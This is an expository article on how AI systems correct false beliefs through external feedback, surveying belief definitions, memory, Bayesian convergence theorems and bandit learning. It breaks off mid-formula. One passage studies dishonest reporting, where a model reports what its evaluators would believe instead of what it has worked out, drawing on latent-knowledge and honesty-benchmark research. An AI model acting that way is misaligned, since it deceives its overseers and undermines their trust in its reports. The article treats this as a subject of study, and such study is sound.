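# How AI systems with false beliefs can correct them through external feedback

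## Beliefs, feedback and convergence in AI systems

AI systems sometimes act on false claims about the world. A coding assistant may assume that a function returns a list when it returns a single number. A recipe assistant may keep suggesting peanut sauce to someone with a peanut allergy. More reasoning does not always expose such a mistake, because it may start from the same false claim. External feedback, which is any information from outside the system about whether a claim is correct, can expose the mistake.

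Such feedback has three main sources: test environments, people and other AI agents. A test environment is anything the system can act on and get a result from, as when the coding assistant runs its program and the program crashes. People give feedback when, for example, a user tells a calendar assistant that the dentist's appointment is on Thursday, not Tuesday. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. One agent might plan a day in Rome, and a second might check the plan and object that the museum closes on Mondays. All three sources can mislead, because tests miss bugs, users misremember, and the second agent may have learned the same wrong opening hours as the first.

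Feedback succeeds when the system converges on the truth, meaning that its probability of stating the true claim approaches 1 and stays there as feedback accumulates. The system may instead keep its original false belief, move toward the truth and then revert, or settle on a different false belief.

### What it means for an AI system to believe something

People disagree about whether an AI system has a mind and whether it believes anything in the way a person does. Researchers can study false beliefs without settling these questions if they define belief by behaviour. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2023, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates it. Under this definition, a system believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that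 the claim is false.

A navigation app that sends drivers over a bridge believes the bridge is open if it would choose another route on receiving news of a closure. A wall clock runs the same way whether the bridge is open or closed, so its behaviour reveals no belief about the bridge. Belief in this sense doesn't require understanding or experience. Researchers can test for it by changing a system's input and watching whether its behaviour changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) takes the same approach. It describes an AI's decisions with a mathematical model of its behaviour and makes no claim about how the system works internally.

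This definition is useful only if beliefs predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested that on 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (where players must work out who hides a secret role) and social science experiments with results to forecast. They asked each language model 16 questions about every case. The models had to give a probability in some answers and make a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds. From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief, which they used to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the remaining answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Weak models did much worse. Inferred beliefs therefore help predict how strong models behave, at least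 on one-off questions with two possible answers.

A system's behaviour in familiar situations may not be enough to predict what it would do in a new one. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly what each treatment does to its usual patients. A hospital then uses it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but they would lead to opposite treatment decisions for the new patients.

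AI systems can also act in ways that contradict what they report. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model from OpenAI navigate a text maze with a key and a locked door. In three failures they give as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still moved that way. Under the behavioural definition of belief, the agent believed the way was open, because it acted as if it were. Okcu and colleagues instead interpret such cases as the model having the information but not acting on it. On either interpretation, feedback that corrects what a system reports may not change what it does.

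### Where a belief sits, and how feedback gets there

The simplest way for an AI system to store its beliefs is as a list of explicit probabilities. A diagnostic program might list ten possible engine faults with a probability for each. When a mechanic enters a test result, the program recalculates the probabilities, and anyone can read the system's beliefs from the list.

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are much harder to read. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most of what the model believes at the start of a conversation, such as that Paris is in France, is stored in the weights, with no label to show where. Feedback can change the weights only through training or direct editing. In one common form of training, a program or a person marks the model's answers, and an algorithm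 adjusts the weights to make well-marked answers more probable. Correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't change its weights. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most working agents rely on stores of information that people can inspect because knowledge in the weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update.

The user's correction enters the model's context, which is the text it can see while it works, including the conversation and the results of any tools it has run. The correction takes effect immediately. Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore hold different beliefs at the same time, and the difference can arise without any new evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. The stretch of reasoning that the model had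 already written accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

Each session of Claude Code, a programming agent, begins with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Files carry over instructions from the user and notes that Claude writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar feature for developers, which lets the model create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions.

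*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes how memory files work. At each step, the system retrieves stored text relevant to the task and adds it to the current input, without changing the model's weights. A correction therefore has no effect unless the system retrieves it, and a false note can bring back the same mistake in every session. However, people can read the files directly. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory designs, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores as the easiest to trace and delete from, and memory inside the model as the hardest.

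A model's weights and its notes can conflict. For example, the weights may favour last year's prime minister while a note names the new one. Experiments can test which one determines the model's next answer.

### True, stable and honest

Consistent answers are weak evidence that an AI system has converged on the truth. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine models from 2024, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A popular method that detects errors by looking for disagreement among samples did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors,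 and sometimes worse.

Of the questions on which one model kept repeating an error, a larger model from another company made the same error on only 9.6%. Asking the first model again would have revealed little. This is a large part of the case for external feedback, though a second model is a weaker check than a test result because both models may make the same mistake.

A system's beliefs can also be confused with its reports. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. It takes the belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw the same distinction using an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's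 measurements. In a variation on their example, suppose the wind gauge jams at zero on a windy day. If the AI has no sign of the fault and reports that the day is calm, its report is honest but false. If it has worked out that the gauge is stuck and still reports calm because its evaluators trust the gauge, it is being dishonest, though its report looks the same from outside.

The difference matters because feedback usually applies to what a system reports. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to say whether the code works, or to say what the engineer would think. These two policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such code. They prove that if the evaluator would make a mistake in any situation outside training, no method that rewards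 only behaviour can guarantee that the model learns the honest policy, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should one piece of feedback move a belief? Bayes' rule, the standard answer in probability theory, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:99 mean one chance for the claim against 99 for its rival, which is a probability of 1%. The rule is

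posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and an observation E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

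Suppose a coding agent assigns a 1% probability to a bug being in a third-party library, and the bug is in fact there. Each test it runs gives a result that is twice as probable if the library is at fault as if it isn't, so each result doubles the odds. They start at 1:99 and reach 128:99 after seven results, a probability of 56%. If the agent had started at one in a million, it would have needed 20 results to pass 50%, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If it had started at zero, no amount of evidence would have changed its belief, because zero times any number is zero.

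The example assumes that every result points towards the truth and that the results are independent of one another. Real tests of this strength would point the wrong way a third of the time, and each misleading result would halve the odds, so the agent would need about 21 tests on average to get seven more correct results than misleading ones. Independence matters because running an identical test ten times may add nothing to the first run.

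Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) apply this form to language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treating the text in the context as the evidence. Equal steps in log odds produce unequal steps in probability, so the agent's first result raises the probability of the true claim from 1% to 2%, while its seventh raises it from 39% to 56%. A learner that seems to ignore early feedback may therefore be updating correctly.

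Language models follow the rule only loosely. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models real biological results one at a time and asked for the probability of a hypothesis after each. They measured every update as a change in log odds. All the models they tested assigned more probability to the truth as results came in, but the updates tended to be larger than the evidence justified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, yet their stated probabilities scored no better than a constant answer of 50%.

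The current probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, give the example of a coin of unknown bias. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both lead an ideal learner to predict heads with probability 0.5, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. The ideal learner would also give 64 past tosses the same weight whether it read the full record or just the totals. Nine open models instead gave the full record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the totals the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figure was 58 to 67 in either form. The amount of new feedback needed to overturn a false belief can therefore depend on how the old evidence is presented.

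Statisticians have theorems on when updating of this kind must end at the truth. For a working system, the rule leaves five questions that the learner's design has to answer:

1. Can the system represent the truth? If the true claim starts with probability zero, or is missing from the hypotheses altogether, nothing later can rescue it.
2. Does it gather telling evidence? An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses multiplies the odds by 1, however often it comes.
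3. Is the feedback informative? Random mistakes slow a learner down. Mistakes that follow a pattern can teach it the pattern.
4. Does the system use the evidence it receives, in the right direction and by about the right amount, and in its actions as well as its reports?
5. Does the correction last? Today's posterior has to be tomorrow's prior, and for a language model that means the correction must outlive the context in which it arrived.

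## When updating on evidence reaches the truth, and when it cannot

A learner that only observes is the easiest kind to analyse because it can't affect what it sees next. One example is a program that records whether each request to a server succeeds or fails. Each record is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The program holds several hypotheses about that distribution and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

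### Why the truth gains on average

Suppose the learner gives the true hypothesis some probability above zero. A single observation may still point the wrong way. Write p(x) for the true probability of an observation x, and q(x) for its probability under a rival hypothesis. The likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is q(x)/p(x), and its average over what actually happens is

Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] = Σ q(x) = 1.

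Each observation therefore multiplies the odds against the truth by a number that averages 1, so the expected odds stay where they are. (If the rival allows outcomes that are in fact impossible, the average is below 1 and the expected odds fall.)

If the odds against the truth stay level on average, the probability of the truth rises on average, unless the observations can't distinguish the hypotheses at all. This probability equals 1/(1 + odds against), which is a convex function of the odds, so a fall in the odds raises the probability more than an equal rise lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

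For example, suppose a learner gives even odds to a true claim and a false one, then runs a test that is right two times in three. The odds against the truth fall from 1 to 1/2 with probability 2/3 and rise to 2 with probability 1/3, so their average stays at 1. The learner's probability for the true claim moves to 2/3 or 1/3 in those same cases, so its average rises from 1/2 to 5/9, or about 56%.

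The learner itself doesn't expect this rise, because only someone who knows the truth can predict which way the belief will drift. The learner expects the test to favour each claim half the time, so its expected belief afterwards is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, which is the 50% it started with. For any evidence, a Bayesian learner's expected posterior equals its prior, so its belief is a martingale under its own probabilities. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the intuition that a learner who expected to change its mind in a known direction would already have done so.

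Bad luck can also mislead the learner only so far, because the odds against the truth are never negative and stay level on average. Any such quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. A learner that starts at even odds therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving the truth a probability below 1/21, however long it watches.

A rise on average is not yet convergence. For that, the learner needs the law of large numbers, by which the share of correct test results settles at two thirds. After 300 tests, about 200 will have doubled the odds in favour of the truth and 100 will have halved them, which multiplies the odds by about 2^100. In general, the average gain per observation in the log odds of the truth over a rival is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

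D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It measures how fast evidence separates a rival from the truth.

### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that learning of this kind succeeds under very general conditions. Suppose the truth is drawn at random from the learner's own prior and then generates independent observations. Suppose also that the truth is identifiable, meaning that no two hypotheses imply the same distribution of observations. Then, with probability 1, the learner's posterior concentrates around the truth. If a coin's true heads rate is 0.5, for instance, the probability the learner assigns to a rate between 0.499 and 0.501 approaches 1, and the same holds for any narrower range around 0.5.

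*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. The learner's estimates form a martingale, and martingales of this type must converge to a limit. The long-run frequencies of the outcomes in an infinite run of data also determine the distribution that produced them, so the limit must be the right answer.

Without identifiability, more data may never settle the question. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of someone who hears the results of coin tosses and must work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination.

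Doubts about the source of feedback can cause the same trouble. Suppose a learner gives a claim a probability of 50% and consults a reviewer. The learner is 90% sure that the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and gives a 10% probability to the reviewer being wrong 80% of the time. Over a very long series, 80% of the verdicts favour the claim. This result is equally likely if the claim is true and the reviewer is usually right, or if the claim is false and the reviewer is usually wrong. The learner's probability for the claim therefore rises to 90% and stops there, even if the claim is false. Liang describes a related result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, in which even tiny doubts about the evidence's reliability can leave two learners permanently disagreeing.

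Doob's theorem is also limited by the learner's prior. It guarantees success for all truths except those in some set to which that prior gives probability zero, and the set may be enormous. For example, the theorem holds for a learner that starts out certain that a coin's heads rate is one third, but that learner will be wrong about any coin with a different rate.

Miller replies that this objection applies only to badly chosen priors. If a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis, the learner can spread its prior over all possible values, and the set of exceptions has zero length, area or volume. He concedes that the theorem can't be used to tell whether any particular truth is among the exceptions, and that when a hypothesis takes infinitely many numbers to describe, the exceptions can be numerous even under a sensible-looking prior.

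### Schwartz's condition

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem about one given truth, with no set of exceptions. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, compares it with Doob's. Schwartz's theorem has two conditions:

- Some statistical test can separate the truth from all the hypotheses outside a chosen neighbourhood, with error rates that shrink to zero as data accumulate.
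- The prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within every Kullback-Leibler distance of the truth, however small.

If both hold, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood approaches 1 with probability 1.

*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) outlines a proof that shows why the prior must put weight near the truth. The posterior probability of a set of wrong hypotheses is a fraction. The numerator adds up how well those hypotheses predicted the data compared with the truth, weighted by the prior, and the denominator does the same for all hypotheses. The numerator shrinks exponentially as data come in. The fraction goes to zero only if the denominator shrinks more slowly, and prior weight on hypotheses very close to the truth ensures that it does.

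With a fair coin, a hypothesis of 49% heads has a divergence from the truth of 0.0002, while a hypothesis of 60% heads has a divergence of 0.0204. After 1,000 tosses, the first typically fits the data about 82% as well as the truth, and the second about one 700-millionth as well. A learner that gives no probability to a heads rate of exactly 50% can therefore still close in on it, as long as it gives some probability to the values just around it.

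Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn describes measurements that fall in an interval whose width is known but whose position is not. Each position allows values that any other rules out, so the divergence between any two positions is infinite. No prior can therefore meet the condition, but the learner still finds the right position.

### Truths outside the prior

If the prior gives no probability to the truth or to anything near it, no evidence can help. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is therefore to assign probabilities of 0 or 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give a small probability, perhaps one in a million, even to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Language models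 can have a related problem in training, when a correct answer is so improbable that the model never produces it for a verifier to mark.

A learner's model is misspecified when every hypothesis available to it is false. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that such a learner's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

Consider a fair coin and a learner that allows only two heads rates, 0.3 and 0.6, and starts at even odds between them. The divergences are

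D(0.5‖0.3) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

D(0.5‖0.6) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

Each toss moves the log odds towards 0.6 by the difference, about 0.067 on average. After 100 tosses the average log odds are about 6.7, or odds of roughly 800 to 1 for a false claim. In about 14% of 100-toss runs, the coin lands heads 44 times or fewer, and the learner favours 0.3 instead. After 1,000 tosses the average log odds are 67, and the learner will almost certainly have become nearly sure of 0.6.

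The learner can't tell from its posterior that both hypotheses fit badly, because Bayes' rule compares them only with each other. Liang points out that a learner of this type can grow more confident in a hypothesis even as the data become less and less probable under it. An outside check would easily reveal the mistake. If the heads rate were 0.6, 1,000 tosses should give about 600 heads, and the 500 or so that actually appear are more than six standard deviations too few.

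The remedy is to include the truth among the hypotheses. If the learner had given a heads rate of 0.5 a prior of just 1% and split the rest evenly among the others, it would typically have needed about 190 tosses to consider 0.5 as likely as 0.6. With more tosses, it would have favored 0.5.

The closest hypothesis in Berk's sense is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, which may not be the closest number. Suppose a bug crashes a program in 5% of runs, and the learner allows only rates of 1% and 10%. The 1% hypothesis is numerically nearer, but its divergence from the truth is 0.041, against 0.017 for the 10% hypothesis. The learner settles on 10%, because a rate of 1% makes every crash very surprising. A tie is worse, because the learner never settles. If a coin is fair and the learner allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, the odds depend on how many more heads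 than tails have come up. An excess of ten heads is ordinary after 100 tosses and gives odds of 58 to 1 for 0.6. Later the excess will swing the other way, and the learner will keep switching between near-certainty in 0.6 and near-certainty in 0.4.

With finitely many possible outcomes, small errors in a model usually cause small errors in the conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, found that this can fail when observations are measurements on a continuous scale. In one example, a learner has to estimate an average between 0 and 1 from a single measurement of 0.5. Two models agree except in a tiny window around 0.5, where the second makes the measurement nearly impossible under all but the most extreme hypotheses. The first model gives an estimate of 0.5, and the second gives one close to 1.

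One could object that nobody would choose the second model without having seen the measurement. Owhadi and colleagues answer that any worst-case analysis looks for the model that does the most damage given the data. That is fair, but it means their result shows what can go wrong without showing how often it does.

### Freedman's counterexamples

David Freedman showed in the 1960s that the number of possible outcomes also matters for correctly specified learners. According to Belot, Freedman proved that with finitely many outcomes, such as the faces of a die, the learner converges on a truth exactly when that truth is in the support of the prior. With infinitely many outcomes, the truth must still be in the support, but that doesn't guarantee convergence.

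In Freedman's 1963 counterexample, the data are random positive integers. For any true distribution and any false one, he built a prior that has the truth in its support but leads the learner to certainty about the false one. The prior contains a sequence of hypotheses that approach the truth, but their weights shrink so fast that they never outweigh the false one. Some critics objected that building such a prior requires knowing the truth, so the example might show only very bad luck.

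He answered them in his 1965 paper with a construction that Kleijn describes. Suppose a program reports errors with infinitely many possible code numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), and every code has some chance of appearing. A learner puts half its prior probability on a single false distribution that allows every code. It spreads the other half over hypotheses that each rule out at least one code. Some of these are extremely close to the truth, wrong only in ruling out code one billion, for example. But every code eventually appears, and each new one eliminates all the hypotheses that had ruled it out. If the second half was spread suitably, all of the learner's probability ends up on the false distribution.

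Schwartz's condition explains this failure. A hypothesis that gives zero probability to an event that can happen has an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, however close it is in other respects. The prior therefore puts plenty of weight near the truth in the ordinary sense, but none on hypotheses that are close in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Schwartz's theorem requires.

Freedman also proved that such failures are typical in one mathematical sense, because the pairs of a truth and a prior for which the learner converges form a "meagre" set. A meagre set is made up of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every region of the space contains a smaller region with none of the set's points. The fractions, for example, are meagre among the points on a line. Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely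 many unknowns. Kleijn thinks the result shows only that the prior must meet a further condition, which Schwartz had already found. Good priors do exist for Freedman's problem. Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) notes that a learner with a "tail-free" prior converges to the truth, whatever it is.

### The dispute over Bayesian confidence

The philosopher Belot used these results to charge Bayesianism, as a theory of rationality, with "orgulity", an old word for pride. A Bayesian learner facing an identifiable problem must assign probability zero to failing to converge, even where failure is typical in Freedman's sense.

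Belot's main example is a learner that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. The number is rational exactly when the digits eventually repeat the same block forever. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with either answer. He calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the digits so far, some continuation would bring the probability of "rational" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

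One can make an open-minded learner waver forever by showing it digits from a repeating sequence until it leans towards "rational", then digits from a non-repeating sequence until it leans away, and so on. Belot proves that sequences with this effect are typical, in that all the others form a meagre set. A learner that isn't open-minded does no better in principle, because at some point it settles permanently on an answer that some continuation of the digits would prove wrong. Belot accepts that every method of guessing, Bayesian or not, fails at this task, but he objects to the Bayesian learner's certainty that it will succeed.

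Belot thinks rational learners can have open-minded priors for such questions. Someone studying a physical system that may be chaotic or periodic has good reason never to treat the question as settled by finite evidence. Belot also raises a problem that affects every prior. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, the average forecast matches how often it snows, both on days when snow seemed likely and on days when it didn't. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated but fails to be calibrated on typical sequences of weather.

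Other philosophers doubt that "typical" in this sense has anything to do with what a learner should expect. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* quotes Simon Huttegger, who argues that topology is a theory of closeness, that probability is a theory of rational belief, and that no general principle connects them. The paper also gives an example that supports him. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens form a meagre set. Anyone who expected the typical outcome in Belot's sense would therefore have to expect the share of heads not to settle at one half. Belot can still reply that his argument requires a learner to leave only a little room for doubt, and that confidence in its own prior is a poor reason to leave none.

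Another reply rejects one of the rules of probability. The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive claims is true equals the sum of their probabilities. *Bayesian Humility* (Elga, 2016) argues that Bayesians who reject this rule may rationally doubt that they will converge, and *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) argues similarly. But *Deceptive Credences* (Gong et al., 2021) shows that the "modest" beliefs proposed in these two papers can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Philosophers are still studying how convergence depends on the rule, as in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026).

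The dispute may not matter for most practical questions. Zaffora Blando proves that if finite data can determine a quantity to any desired precision, a learner whose prior doesn't rule out any finite run of data converges to the truth on every possible sequence. Her examples include measuring a temperature to more and more digits and finding out whether the first patients in a trial all recovered. Whether a function returns a list is also this kind of question, since running it once can settle it. Belot's hard cases are questions about an entire infinite future, such as whether a server's record of failures will eventually repeat itself forever.

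## How a learner's own choices can protect a false belief

A false belief that a single test could correct will persist if the learner never runs that test. A learner that acts sees only the results of its own actions, and it chooses those actions based on its current beliefs. A coding agent that believes a library is slow will use a different one, so it will never collect the timings that would prove it wrong. The convergence theorems for passive learners don't cover this case because they assume that observations keep arriving whatever the learner believes.

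### An option the learner never tries

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. It knows that option A pays half the time. Option B really pays 70% of the time, but the learner's prior for B's rate is a distribution called Beta(3,7), which works as if the learner had already seen B pay 3 times and fail 7 times. Its first estimate of B's rate is therefore 30%. After s further payments and f further failures, the estimate becomes

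(3 + s) / (10 + s + f).

If the learner always takes the option that looks better, it takes A in the first round. A's results carry no information about B, so the estimate for B stays at 30% and the learner takes A in every later round. The prior gives some probability to every range of rates, including those around the true rate of 70%, so a learner that watched someone else use B would converge on the right answer.

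Now suppose someone makes the learner try B. B looks better than A once 3 + s exceeds 7 + f, which means that payments must outnumber failures by 5. Their lead grows by 0.4 per trial on average (0.7 − 0.3), so this takes 12.5 trials on average. If the learner then goes back to choosing for itself, there is still an 18% chance that failures will eventually push B's estimate below 50%, after which the learner will return to A for good.

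The learner tends to correct the opposite mistake. If it thought that B worked 70% of the time when it really worked 30% of the time, it would choose B, see it fail and switch to A. The errors that remain are mostly underestimates of options the learner avoids.

### Greedy learners

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A greedy learner always takes the option it currently estimates to be best. Its regret is the total payoff it loses by not always taking the option that is actually best.

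A greedy learner can fail even if it doesn't start with a pessimistic prior. Suppose a learner knows nothing about either option, tries each one once, and then always picks the one with the higher average. With a probability of 15% (0.5 × 0.3), A pays and B doesn't. B's average is then 0 and A's can never fall to 0, so the learner never tries B again.

More initial data may reduce the risk of a lasting false belief only slowly. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a model in which customers read all earlier reviews of two products and buy whichever looks better. Suppose each product starts with N reviews, and the difference in quality is too small for N reviews to show reliably. The chance that every customer buys the worse product is at least on the order of 1/√N, so a hundred times as many early reviews may cut the risk only tenfold. Customers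 who update Beta priors by Bayes' rule can fail in similar ways.

In many problems, the results of one option also carry information about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this information keeps a greedy learner from settling on an inferior option, for learners that consider finitely many hypotheses about the payoffs. The answer depends on whether one of those hypotheses is a "decoy", meaning that it ranks an inferior option best and predicts that option's payoff correctly. In the example above, "A pays 50% and B pays 30%" is a decoy because it ranks A best and gives A's true payoff. If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each option has some chance of choosing the inferior option forever. If none exists, its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

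A learner that knew the two rates add up to 120% would face no decoy, because it could work out B's rate from A's. Problems rarely have such helpful structure. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning fails in almost all problems where an option's payoff is a linear function of its features. But they proved only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and it may be very small.

### When planning ahead is not enough

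A greedy learner ignores the value of information. A learner that plans ahead may explore, which means giving up some immediate reward in order to learn. The Beta(3,7) prior gives a 9% chance that B yields a reward more than half the time, so a learner with enough rounds left would find a few trials of B worthwhile. Other priors can make exploration look dangerous or pointless even to a perfect planner.

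Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, built a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They take any habit that a computer program could follow and add a hypothesis about it to the agent's ordinary prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They call this outcome "hell".

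Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the hell hypothesis has 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior, or a probability of about 99%. While the agent keeps to its habit, both predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the 99% never changes. Departing from the habit has an expected value of at most about 0.01, because it brings no reward under the hell hypothesis and at most 1 otherwise. The agent therefore keeps to the habit unless it expects almost no reward from it.

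Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause problems, so it isn't evidence that ordinary priors do the same. But it gives some weight to every computable environment, which shows that doing so doesn't ensure that an agent ever tests its pessimistic beliefs.

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, give an example with no threat. Options A and B can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The learner gives a 90% probability to the hypothesis that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0. It spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all possible payoff probabilities for the two options, so the prior has full support. In truth, A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. A learner that maximises its expected payoff chooses A forever, however patient it is.

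The learner keeps choosing A because it sees nothing to lose by waiting. If A ever gives a reward other than 1/2, the pessimistic hypothesis must be false, and the learner can try B then. Meanwhile it collects 1/2 in every round. But A always gives 1/2, and each such reward makes the pessimistic hypothesis more probable. After ten rounds, its probability has risen from 90% to 99.8%. Even if A gave a different reward once in 10,000 rounds, the learner would wait 10,000 rounds on average before trying B.

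This failure requires a prior that links the two options. If the learner treated them as independent, A's results would give it no information about B, so it would have no reason to wait. Fudenberg and He also prove that, whatever the truth, the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero as its patience grows if the density of its prior stays within fixed multiples of a product of independent Dirichlet priors, which extend Beta priors to more than two outcomes. The Beta(3,7) prior meets this condition.

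### Beliefs and actions that confirm each other

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes in general terms where a learner that acts on its beliefs can settle. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief fits the results of that action as closely as any belief it considers possible. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in Berk's theorem for passive learners, but the data now depend on the action. Taking A while believing that B pays 30% is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because A is the best action given that belief and A's results fit the belief perfectly. The paper proves that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

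A learner with a misspecified model can stay wrong even while it keeps trying every option. One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the comment has no effect, but the instructor believes the second score equals the first plus some effect of the comment, plus noise.

Suppose the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises below-average ones. Students who did badly usually do better next time and those who did well usually do worse, so scores rise by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and fall by 0.8 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and begins to criticise slightly above-average performances too. The results still seem to favour criticism. The instructor keeps using both comments but never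 discovers the mistake, because the choice of comment depends on the first score. If the instructor chose by coin toss instead, the average change would be zero after either comment.

### A correct model that never finds the slope

One might hope that a learner with a correct model, no excluded possibilities and constantly changing actions would escape these traps. In December 2026, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, showed that it generally doesn't. Their learner chooses a number x in each period and sees an outcome

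y = α + βx + noise.

The learner must learn both the intercept α and the slope β. The noise is normal with variance 1, and the learner's prior is a normal distribution that gives some probability to every region of (α, β) values. In the main example, x is a firm's advertising, y is its sales, α is its baseline sales and β is the return on advertising. Advertising costs x²/2, so a firm that maximises its expected profit for the current period sets x equal to b, its current estimate of β.

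Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that the baseline is 26 and the slope is 8. It sets x to 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. True average sales are also 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the firm sees no sign that its belief is wrong. At x = 9 it would expect 98 and get 100 on average, but it has no reason to choose 9. Such beliefs form a curve, and each one is a Berk-Nash equilibrium when paired with the advertising level that is optimal under that belief.

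Noise keeps changing the firm's estimates, however, so x keeps moving. Two different values of x are enough to separate the intercept from the slope, given enough data at each. The question is whether the firm's own adjustments add up to enough variation. Write V for the precision of the slope estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance, and D for the gap between the next x and the average of past ones. Each observation changes the precision by

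V_new = V + [A / (A + 1)] × D²,

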